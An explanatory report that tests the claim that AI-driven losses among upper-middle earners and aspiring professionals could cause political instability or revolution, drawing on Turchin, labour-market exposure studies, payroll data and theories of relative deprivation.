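# Could AI-driven losses among upper-middle earners destabilise politics, and do revolutions start at the top?

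## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Some economists and social theorists argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will cut the earnings and prospects of lawyers, programmers, consultants and other well-paid professionals, and that such losses endanger a political order more than losses among the poor do. The argument combines a forecast about the labour market with the much older idea that revolutions begin with frustrated people near the top of society rather than with the hungry, and one can accept either without the other.

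The claim is about *upper-middle earners*, people roughly between the 80th and 99th percentiles of income who live mainly on salaries or fees. Most of them are not part of the *elite*, meaning people who hold power, high office or great wealth, although several writers on the subject use "elite" for both groups.

### The argument as a chain

To get from AI to political upheaval, five things have to happen:

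1. AI cuts the pay of upper-middle earners, or closes the careers that lead to such pay.
2. The losers become aggrieved.
3. They have the skills and contacts to organise.
4. They find allies among the public or inside the state.
5. The state fails to absorb or suppress them.

If each of the five links had, to pick an invented figure, an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A persuasive case about AI and professional jobs is therefore not enough to show that revolution is likely.

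### Who makes the argument

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of historical crises, gave the most complete version, with all five links, in a 2023 essay. He argues that earlier machines hurt men without college degrees, who lacked leaders and organisation and could do little more than vote for populists, whereas AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who know how to organise. He worries most about new law graduates. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. By 2020 their starting salaries had long since split into two clusters, with about a quarter of reported salaries near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. If AI takes legal work as well, Turchin expects revolutionary groups to recruit from those who lose out, and he has no confidence that a gridlocked political system will stop them. The essay draws on his theory of *elite overproduction*,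 his term for when a society has more elites and would-be elites than elite positions.

The columnist Megan McArdle started from a similar forecast but predicted a milder political response. In a column in the Bend Bulletin (2024), she suggested that AI might take over high-status knowledge work and leave people the tasks it still does badly, such as chopping vegetables or helping an elderly person in the bathroom. She expected an electoral "revolt of the educated people who are losing ground", with the working-class turn to protectionism and Donald Trump as her precedent.

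The economist Tyler Cowen makes an even milder prediction. At a conference covered in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners might lose out, mainly in status. He expects disorientation, but not mass unemployment or revolution.

*The End Of Upward Mobility*, by Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026), describes a "homoploutic" class, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", made up of people who are in the top tenth for pay, capital income and total income. About 3 per cent of Americans belong to it, and AI is about to test its position by changing the relation between labour and capital. The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), puts this class's capital income at about $20,500 a person, or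 more than $80,000 for a family of four. Such a family can lose a salary without falling into need. This is a problem for the larger argument, because some of the people with the most pay to lose also own a share of any income AI produces.

The idea predates ChatGPT. In the mid-2010s, a former computer-vision researcher asked in The Conversation whether AI could bring a "white-collar rebellion". He argued that the Luddites, the English workers who attacked industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, failed because they were marginal and badly organised, misidentified the cause of their problems and had little public support. Displaced professionals, he argued, would have influential friends and the rhetorical skill to win sympathy. After a wave of white-collar layoffs, a writer for UnHerd (2026) predicted a severe political shock through elections and broken party coalitions, but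 called revolution unlikely.

These writers disagree about what happens to everyone else, which affects whether professionals who lose status can find allies. Turchin assumes that decades of poor pay have left ordinary workers angry, so a frustrated lawyer will find supporters among them. The *Conversation* writer assumes that the public will be jobless too. McArdle thinks that working-class people might be happier if their relative position improved, and Cowen thinks that most Americans will find the new world more normal. If McArdle and Cowen are right, the professionals will be seeking support from people whose status has just risen. In the version of the claim where AI hurts the well-paid and helps those who earn less, the professionals' grievance is therefore easier to believe, but an alliance with lower earners is harder to form.

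### What each link has to show

Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. This measures *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. It does not show *displacement*, an actual loss of jobs, pay or career openings because a technology does the work. A law firm whose associates draft contracts in half the time may dismiss some of them, or it may lower its prices and draft more contracts. Turchin goes from this estimate to claiming an army of young people with no employment prospects, which would need separate evidence of displacement.

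Displacement also differs from *wage compression*, a narrowing of the gap between higher and lower wages. The gap can narrow because pay at the top falls or because pay lower down rises faster. A narrower gap between workers does not necessarily mean a more equal society. Andrew Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, expects AI to help weaker workers catch up with stronger ones while the owners of capital gain most.

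Whether any of this produces a grievance depends on what people expected. *Relative deprivation* is the sense of having less than one expected, or less than comparable people have, so a consultant on $180,000 can feel it while a cleaner on $30,000 may not. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, traces the idea to Alexis de Tocqueville, who held that revolutions often happen after conditions improve, because people then demand more than the government can deliver.

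An aggrieved person must still decide to act. The *opportunity cost of protest* is what that person gives up, in earnings and prospects, by spending time on political action or taking risks for it. Someone with a large salary and a professional licence has a lot to lose. Turchin's unemployed law graduates have, in his phrase, "nothing to lose but their crushing student loans". A loss of income can therefore push people towards politics both by angering them and by leaving them with less to lose. A partial loss that leaves a lawyer employed may only cause anger.

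Members of the elite, and people who aspire to join it, become dangerous to a government when they form a *counter-elite*, a group that organises against the existing regime. Turchin thinks popular discontent needs a counter-elite to direct it. A counter-elite in turn needs followers, or allies in the army, the courts or the ministries.

Turchin has become less definite about how crises end. In 2023 he wrote that societies in this predicament usually end in revolution, civil war or both. *How Do Societies End “End Times”?* (Turchin, 2025) compares a society heading for crisis to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley. Hardly anything can deflect the ball on its way down, but the valley opens at the crisis point, and some of the paths out avoid revolution and civil war. Most of them still pass through a long period of disintegration.

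### Four meanings of "revolutions start at the top"

Turchin's remark that the masses do not make revolutions can mean several things. It may mean that rulers and elites fall out with one another before the crowd joins in, which a historian can test by putting events in order. It may mean that leaders come from the upper strata, which can be tested with biographies. It may mean that participants come from the upper strata too, which requires evidence about the rank and file from arrest records, membership lists or surveys. Or it may mean that losses among the better-off cause revolutions.

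The AI argument depends on the claim about causes, which is the hardest of the four to establish. Studying only revolutions cannot establish it, however many are included, because that leaves out every case in which the better-off lost ground and no revolution followed. Testing the claim requires comparing places or periods that had such losses with those that did not.

Evidence for one meaning of the claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Turchin observes that lawyers supply a disproportionate share of revolutionary leaders and names Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show whether blocked legal careers drove them to revolution. He also names Lincoln and Gandhi, and says a law degree is the surest route to political office for Americans who are not very rich. Lawyers are common in politics of every kind, so we would expect some to lead revolutions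 whatever the cause.

One of these meanings can also hold without the others. If a bread shortage brings crowds into the streets and two barristers take charge of them, the leaders come from the top but the cause does not. If ministers and generals quarrel over a lost war while their own incomes are rising, the split at the top comes first, but nobody there has suffered an economic loss. Losses among the better-off could even bring down a regime without any of them joining the uprising, if ruined professionals stopped defending a government that soldiers and workers then overthrew.

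### Revolution, coup, revolt and election upset

In this report, a *revolution* is the replacement of a regime by force, with mass participation. In a *coup*, people inside the state, usually soldiers or officials, seize power for themselves. A failed revolt leaves the regime in place, and an election upset replaces the government under the existing rules. *Political instability* covers political violence, regime crises, coups, revolutions and the breakdown of constitutional rules.

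The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whom Mounk quotes, matched different outcomes to different levels of schooling: alienated university graduates prepare revolutions, graduates of technical and secondary schools plan coups, and people who left after primary school engage in more frequent but less significant unrest. The scheme may be too neat, but Huntington specified which outcome he was predicting. Mounk's own list of recent American turmoil includes the Tea Party, Occupy Wall Street, the summer of 2020, the assault on the Capitol and the election of Donald Trump. Every item on that list would fit a forecast of "instability", but none would fit a forecast of revolution.

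An election upset also requires fewer conditions than a revolution. Voting takes an hour and carries almost no risk, so the people who lose out need only enough others to vote the same way. They don't have to be good at organising, and the state doesn't have to be too weak to contain them. McArdle's prediction could therefore come true in full even if Turchin's fails.

### Who the upper-middle earners are

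The American figures give a sense of scale. Median household income comes from the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026), and the Bureau's figure for the top tenth comes from Christopher Rugaber's report *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (2026). For individuals, the table multiplies by 52 the weekly full-time pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) and in *Employed full time* (2026), a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The personal-finance site DQYDJ estimates where the top 1 per cent begins for households and for individuals, and its figure for individuals counts business and investment income as well as pay.

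| Point on the distribution | Household, per year | One person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $87,460 | about $64,000 |
| 90th percentile | $261,300 | about $152,000 |
| Start of the top 1 per cent | about $705,000 | about $507,000 |

The 90th percentile of household income lies near the middle of the upper-middle band. A household with two people earning $131,000 each reaches it, although neither earner would be in the top tenth of full-time workers. Rugaber reported that household income at that percentile grew by 1.7 per cent after inflation in 2025, so the band entered 2026 without a general fall in income. Pay has looked weaker since. FRED's ninth-decile weekly earnings rose by only 0.8 per cent before inflation in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

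Above this band, the top 1 per cent includes people whose fortunes come from ownership, and AI may well enrich them. Graduates are a much larger group, found both within the band and below it. About 40 per cent of Americans hold at least a bachelor's degree, according to another essay in UnHerd, and 45 per cent of graduates work in jobs that do not require their degree even ten years after finishing. The upper-middle band holds only 19 per cent of the population, so even if everyone in it had a degree, more than half of all graduates would fall outside it. Mounk puts the median income of households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree at $117,600 a year, when the national median was $80,610. A household on $117,600 is comfortable but well short of the top tenth.

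Office-holders are another distinct group. The number of positions of real social power stays more or less fixed, according to the summary of Turchin's theory that the Hoover Institution published with an interview. AI can reduce lawyers' fees without changing the number of Senate seats. Yet Turchin's essay on AI calls everyone with an advanced degree an elite worker, and Mounk cites Francis Fukuyama's complaint that Turchin's elite is sometimes the top 1 per cent, sometimes the top 10 per cent and sometimes any college-educated professional. With a definition that loose, a poor job market for junior programmers can be mistaken for a crisis of the ruling class.

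The professions also divide into *incumbents*, who already hold well-paid or high-status positions, and *aspirants*, who have trained for such positions but do not yet hold them. A firm that stops hiring juniors but keeps its partners hurts aspirants and may make incumbents richer. Cowen's finance partners are incumbents, with money, contacts and a lot to lose. Turchin's law graduates are aspirants, and those who start near $60,000 earn about as much as the median full-time worker, so they are not upper-middle earners. They have less to lose by revolting than the partners do, but also less money and fewer contacts to organise with.

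## Whose earnings AI threatens

The first step in the argument, that upper-middle earners lose pay or careers to AI, matters only to the claim that losses among the better-off cause revolutions. Forecasts of what AI can do suggest that well-paid professionals will be most affected, but employment records since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suggest that it has been workers in their early twenties, many of whom would probably never have become upper-middle earners.

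### Measuring exposure

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Michael Webb (2019) measured an occupation's exposure to a technology by how much the tasks in its job description overlapped with those described in the technology's patents. By this measure, low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. In a podcast interview, *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), he said that exposure to AI rises with pay, peaks at about the 88th percentile of jobs ranked by salary and then falls, so that chief executives are less exposed than lawyers and accountants.

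That peak lies inside the upper-middle band, so the figure fits the political argument well. But Webb gave it from memory, and the patents behind it predate ChatGPT. Exposure is also scored by occupation, so a lawyer earning $60,000 has the same score as one earning $600,000.

Many later studies use a method that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks, and used GPT-4 to assess whether an AI system could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. A task scores 1 if a general chatbot could save that much time on its own, 0.5 if it would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its task scores. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights each task by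 the share of working time it takes up.

Suppose a lawyer spends half the week on research and drafting (score 1), 30 per cent on reviewing documents held in the firm's own systems (0.5) and 20 per cent with clients and judges (0). The lawyer's exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. The 0.5 score, given to tasks that AI can speed up only with extra software, is a convention. Scoring those tasks 0 lowers the lawyer's exposure to 0.5, and scoring them 1 raises it to 0.8. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, and found that this convention determined whether their index counted more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 original. They think no data can settle the choice of score.

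Researchers agree more about which occupations are most exposed to AI than about how many workers are exposed. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) compares two exposure indices, and both put management, business, legal and computer occupations at the top and manual and service work at the bottom. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions and finds that they differ markedly, but all those published since 2021 give physical jobs lower exposure.

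It is less clear where on the pay scale exposure peaks. Manning (2024), in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, used the 2023 measure, which he had helped to build, and put the peak at around $90,000 a year, with exposure still high at six-figure salaries. Webb thought this curve was practically the same as his own. But if exposure stays high above $100,000, there is less reason to think that the very top is safe. And $90,000 lies between median full-time pay and the 90th percentile, so some of the most exposed workers probably earn less than the political argument assumes.

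Other measures track what people actually use AI for. The AI company Anthropic matches conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks, and only 7.6 per cent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match showed measurable use. When they adjusted their index to reflect this usage data, exposure shifted towards better-paid work, especially legal, financial and analytical jobs. But the data cover only one company's users and exclude, for example, lawyers who rely on a specialised legal product. Highly educated workers also report using AI more. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr 2026), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor, cites a Fed survey in which 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10 per cent of those with a high-school education or less.

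None of these measures shows whether exposed workers gain or lose. The economist David Autor explained why in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*. Taxi drivers used to need to know the routes. Once an app supplied them, that expertise lost its value, and existing drivers faced competition from the many more people who could now do the job. Computers also took over much of the bookkeeping in accounting, but accountants' expertise kept its value because they moved into planning and forecasting.

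### Narrower gaps within a job

The hope that AI will help weaker workers catch up rests largely on experiments in which people of differing ability do the same work. In the best known, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company, some of whom had an AI assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. Manning reports that the assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average. Lichtinger reports in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that less experienced agents solved 30 per cent more problems an hour, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

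If a novice solves two problems an hour and a veteran three, a 30 per cent gain for the novice alone raises the novice's rate to 2.6 and cuts the veteran's lead from 50 per cent to about 15 per cent. Employers would then have less reason to pay extra for experience, and pay gaps within the job could narrow. The effect on pay is an inference, because the gains are in output, not pay.

Later experiments included people closer to the upper-middle band. At Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the quality of consultants' work by about 43 per cent for the initially weaker performers and 17 per cent for those in the top half. In another experiment, adults with and without education beyond high school worked on the same business problem, and AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between them.

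Lichtinger accepts these results but doubts that they show much about inequality in the wider economy, because everyone in an experiment does the same task. In a law firm, by contrast, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and plans strategy. AI may help the associate write a better memo, but it may also mean that the firm needs fewer associates. An experiment that gives every worker the tool cannot detect this reduction in hiring.

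If AI makes programmers far more productive and barely helps cleaners, the gap between the two occupations can widen even as weaker programmers catch up with stronger ones. The best-known case of AI helping weaker workers catch up is in customer support, where agents earn only about as much as the 20th percentile of Americans, by Manning's estimate. That case provides little evidence about whether people near the bottom of the pay scale will catch up with lawyers.

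AI could still compress pay in the professions if it made them easier to enter. When a job needs less expertise, more people can do it, and competition pushes down pay, as happened to taxi drivers. In a model by Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, higher productivity tends to widen wage gaps, while easier entry tends to narrow them. The overall result depends on which effect is stronger, and licensing may keep newcomers out of professions such as law and medicine.

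### Jobs and hiring up to late 2026

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month and sorted their occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of job losses across the economy.

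Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent. In 2026 the exposed occupations had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the other occupations (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81), up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in the data for July 2025.

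Young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and among the young, the rate fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. There was no comparable effect on base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Young people's employment fell most where people used AI to automate tasks. Where people used it mainly as an aid, employment held steady or rose, especially among experienced staff.

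Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured what AI caused. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to about 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and working from home as well reduced it to 8 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The education adjustment is hard to interpret because AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's payroll records.

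The case for an AI effect rests on timing and on which workers lost out. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the same research, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They argue that interest rates or remote work alone would not naturally hit the young hardest in the jobs where people use AI to automate tasks.

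Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same damage in the government's household survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June to August, when new graduates enter the market and unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not yet started, raised the rate but did not change the result.

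Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from the payroll count of young programmers. This kind of loss doesn't show up in the unemployment rate, but it matters for the political argument, which is more about blocked careers than poverty. The survey also covers far fewer people than the ADP payroll data, so it could miss a modest effect.

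New graduates are having a hard time finding work, whatever the reason. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites New York Fed figures showing higher unemployment among young recent graduates than among all workers. One Georgia Tech engineering graduate told NPR that she had sent about 450 applications since the previous September and had about 19 interviews but no offers. Her account can't show whether AI was to blame.

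Other studies conflict too, including two contrasted in a research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Using data up to 2024, Johnston and Makridis linked exposure to AI to rising employment across whole sectors. Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers just after ChatGPT appeared, though part of that trend may have begun earlier.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job postings to compare firms instead of occupations. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023, again through slower hiring, while senior employment showed no break in trend. However, in research that considers AI and remote work together, the apparent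 effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply and often disappears, while the effect of remote work remains.

Data on vacancies do not settle the matter. Barr cites Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber's Federal Reserve study of job postings as part of his evidence that AI has displaced few workers across the economy. But postings are an awkward measure of hiring, because AI may encourage employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling. *Execution and Evaluation* also mentions a study in which applicants to occupations more exposed to AI sent more applications after ChatGPT's release and got fewer positive replies. Advertised jobs may therefore have become harder to get even where the number of postings has not fallen.

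### Newcomers have lost more than incumbents

Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that people trying to enter well-paid careers are losing ground, while most of those already in them are not. Webb anticipated this in his 2023 interview. A firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring and wait for staff to leave or retire, so people with years of training keep their jobs while young people go elsewhere. There is therefore some evidence for the first link's claim that AI closes off careers, but very little for its claim that AI cuts the pay of people who already have them.

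However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and co-authors that found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. If such layoffs spread, the losses could be large. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that workers who lose their jobs in big plant closures often take a lasting pay cut of about 25 per cent, and that older people in towns with a single large employer suffer most. A consultant in a big city has other employers nearby, but they may all need fewer consultants at the same time.

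The young workers in the ADP data are also a much broader group than future lawyers and bankers. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 per cent of all workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample, three times the upper-middle band's share of the population. These occupations include customer service as well as software development, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree. Some of the missing jobs would have led to high salaries, but many would not, and the figures do not separate the two.

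Early-career mathematicians are an unusually clear case of aspirants who fear for their future. In October 2026, after months in which AI had solved many open problems, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9 per cent had become more likely to, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026). The survey also found that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research and 10 per cent felt more motivated.

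Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* also reports that 76.3 per cent of those who answered the question expected AI to make a post with a path to tenure harder to get. Some 81 per cent had considered changing their plans, but only 8 per cent had decided to change them. People chose whether to take part, so the most worried may have been the most likely to answer, and the questions were about expectations rather than lost jobs. Still, the survey shows that highly trained people can quickly lose confidence in a career, well before any effect could appear in employment statistics.

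### The case for narrower inequality and the case for wider

Whether AI narrows or widens inequality depends partly on which gap one measures. ITIF's *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, a commentary from a technology policy think tank, argues that inequality would narrow if AI eliminated half of all high-wage jobs, such as those of lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, because fewer people would have high incomes and everyone else would pay less for these services. It attributes high inequality mainly to sports stars earning $50 million and hedge-fund managers earning $500 million, not to doctors earning $500,000.

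The commentary's conclusion is optimistic, but it assumes that a great many professionals lose their jobs, a premise Turchin would recognise. It doesn't address what they do next. If they take mid-paid jobs, they compete with the people already in them, and pay for those jobs may fall too.

According to Manning, Autor argued in Noema magazine that AI could help the middle class by equipping less experienced workers to do more expert work, citing the experiments on writing, programming and customer service. That would narrow the gap by raising less experienced workers, without ruining anyone at the top. Speaking to Mounk, however, Autor made no firm forecast. He thought that AI might leave some fields with fewer, more expert workers and others with many more, less expert ones. He also warned that labour's share of American national income, once above 60 per cent, had already fallen by about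 eight percentage points.

Manning, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI and wrote his essay for the Brookings Institution, expects inequality to widen for two reasons. In the short run, AI raises the productivity of people who already earn well, because they do much of their work at a computer. Later, as AI does more work by itself, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. Even the novices who gained most in the customer-support experiment could lose their jobs once AI handles routine queries and only a few supervisors remain. Manning cites the Swedish payments company Klarna, which laid off 700 employees and about a year later reported that its AI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents.

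Manning and Turchin largely agree on how exposed high earners are to AI but draw opposite conclusions about them, at least for the near future. They differ on whether AI will help professionals do their work or replace them. The answer also depends on whether lower prices bring in enough extra work, which changed over time for bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. Customers later moved online, and teller jobs declined.

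An invented economy of 100 households shows how both sides could be right about inequality. It has 80 care workers, 19 professionals who live on their salaries and one owner of capital. If we rank the households by income, the 10th percentile is a care worker and the 90th is a professional. AI then takes over part of the professionals' work, and their pay falls by 20 per cent. The care workers, whose jobs AI barely affects, get a 10 per cent pay rise, and the owner's income grows by half.

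| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each care worker | $40,000 | $44,000 |
| Each professional | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| The capital owner | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Total income of all 100 households | $9.00 million | $9.56 million |
| 90th percentile ÷ 10th percentile | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Share of the top 1 per cent | 22% | 31% |

This society has become much more equal by the first measure of inequality and much less equal by the second. The professional has lost ground to both of the others. A somewhat similar change happened in the United States before generative AI, although professional pay did not fall. Autor told Mounk that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles narrowed markedly between 2015 and 2020, while incomes at the very top grew "explosively". He attributed much of the rise in low pay since 2015 to minimum wages and a shortage of workers, so a narrower gap today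 is not in itself evidence of an AI effect.

### Homoploutia as a cushion

Unlike the professionals in the example, some real professionals also have income from capital. Being rich in both wages and capital, known as *homoploutia*, changes the result for them. Milanović and Gilman attribute about $80,000 of capital income to a homoploutic family of four. If a family has that income on top of the $200,000 salary, its total income is about $280,000. The salary still falls by $40,000, but if the capital income grows by half, like the owner's, it rises by about $40,000 and the total stays about the same.

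Most well-paid people have no cushion of that size. The 3 per cent of Americans who are homoploutic make up only about three in ten of the top tenth of earners. Wealth is even more unequal than pay, and according to Barr, the bottom half of American households hold less than 3 per cent of it.

How well people could withstand a loss of earnings also depends on what they own. Shares in companies that profit from AI would gain value as their owner's salary fell, but a partner's stake in a law firm might lose value for the same reason as the partner's fees. Established professionals have had time to save and invest. New graduates, whose prospects look worst in the payroll data, have had very little, although some have parents who own shares.

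## How a loss of income or rank leads to political action

Losses among the better-off can cause a revolution only if those affected feel wronged, blame the political order as well as their employer or bad luck, and decide that acting is worth the risk.

### Who feels deprived

In 1966 the sociologist Walter Runciman distinguished individual from group relative deprivation. A consultant who loses her job while her old classmates keep theirs may feel worse off than they are. She may also feel that consultants as a group are losing out to others, such as the owners of AI companies. Only the group grievance gives her a common cause with other consultants.

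A meta-analysis by Smith and co-authors, cited in Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen's *Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence* (2022), pooled 210 studies with about 186,000 participants. Feeling that one's group was deprived predicted collective action, such as strikes, better than feeling personally deprived. Both feelings predicted hostility to the wider system, including distrust of political institutions, equally well. A professional with only a personal grievance may therefore lose faith in the system without taking part in collective action.

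Runciman expected leaders to come from the "doubly deprived", who resent both their group's position and their own place within it. They sound much like Turchin's counter-elite. Osborne, Sibley and colleagues (2015), in *Doubling-down on deprivation*, looked for such people by statistically sorting survey respondents by the pattern of their answers. They found no doubly deprived group among either 6,880 New Zealand adults or 945 academics at Californian public universities, which had just cut salaries by 10 per cent.

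The New Zealand result is clear, but the Californian one is open to argument. The most aggrieved 36 per cent of the Californian academics scored an average of 4.7 out of 5 for group deprivation and 4.2 for individual deprivation. Osborne and colleagues do not consider 4.2 particularly high, but others might. In the New Zealand survey, the correlation between household income and individual deprivation was only about −0.2. Income therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation, which leaves room for many people with good incomes to feel deprived.

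The political scientist Ted Robert Gurr made relative deprivation central to the study of revolt with his 1970 book *Why Men Rebel*. He defined it as a gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. The gap can open when people lose what they had, as when a law partner's fees collapse. Gurr called this decremental deprivation. It can also open when people come to expect more but their opportunities stay the same, which he called aspirational deprivation. For example, a law degree may raise a student's expectations while the number of legal jobs does not grow. Newcomers have so far lost more to AI than incumbents have, so it has probably disappointed expectations more often than it has cut salaries.

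### Expectations that outrun openings

Expectations and living standards can also rise together for years until living standards suddenly fall. James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely after this sequence, known as the J-curve. Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977) explain in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots* that he wanted to reconcile Karl Marx's view that revolution would come when workers' misery grew with Tocqueville's view that it tends to follow improvement.

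Suppose a programmer starts on $80,000 and gets an 8 per cent rise every year for ten years, reaching about $173,000. She expects about $187,000 next year, but her employer cuts her pay by 15 per cent, to about $147,000. She still earns nearly twice her starting salary, but about $40,000 less than she expected. In Davies's theory, her anger comes from that shortfall.

Davies applied the J-curve to the riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities in the 1960s. His evidence was an index of income relative to schooling, but it turned down so early that the theory would have predicted unrest in the mid-1950s. Miller and colleagues used election surveys that asked people whether their finances had improved over the past year. In the North, where most of the riots took place, the share of Black respondents reporting an improvement was 33 per cent in 1956, then 21, 46, 21, 44, 33 and, in 1968,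 32 per cent. Several of these samples had fewer than 100 people, so some of the variation may be noise, but the figures look nothing like the long rise followed by a fall that the J-curve describes.

Miller and colleagues suspected that the instability itself might have mattered. They cite Grofman and Muller, who found that people whose situation had improved or worsened had more potential for political violence than people whose situation had stayed the same. Snyder and Tilly studied political violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found no J-curve either. Davies objected that his theory was about revolutions and need not explain every riot, although he had applied it to strikes and draft riots himself.

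Evidence on revolutions themselves is thinner. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen mention a study by Knutsen that found an association between economic downturns and revolutions, while studies of downturns and civil conflict have produced inconsistent results. But a national downturn hurts people at every income level, so even a firm link between downturns and revolutions would not show that losses near the top caused the revolutions.

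In Huntington's version of the argument, a country that modernises quickly educates people faster than it creates middle-class jobs for them. His example was South Korea, where literacy rose from 22 per cent in 1945 to 88 per cent in 1970. He estimated that the country's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates in 1960 as the profession could absorb.

Mounk finds this convincing for post-war Korea but not for the United States. A Korean law graduate might end up unemployed or in unskilled factory work, whereas he thinks almost any disappointed American academic or writer could earn well above the median wage within five years, for example in advertising or university administration. His argument depends on those alternative jobs remaining available. Many of them are also office jobs, so AI could weaken his argument by eliminating jobs in both the first-choice career and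 the fallback.

### Whether losing rank hurts more than losing money

Cowen told his audience that people who lose status are hurt more than people who gain it are helped. He also argued that losing status hurts more than losing income. Lichtenberg reports no evidence for either claim.

*Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2007), the most relevant study of money and rank, followed the happiness of 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000. It measured changes in income and status in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ. In the year of the change, a rise of one standard deviation in status was worth about as much happiness as a rise of half a standard deviation in income, so income mattered more. Over five years, the same rise in status was worth 2.85 standard deviations of income. People got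 used to a change in income within four years but showed no clear sign of getting used to a change in status.

This supports Cowen's view that rank matters more than money, at least in the long run. The estimates do not separate people who moved up from people who moved down, so they do not show that a fall hurts more than a rise pleases. People on the left adapted to income but not to status, while the reverse was true of people on the right. Unhappiness also does not necessarily lead people to rebel.

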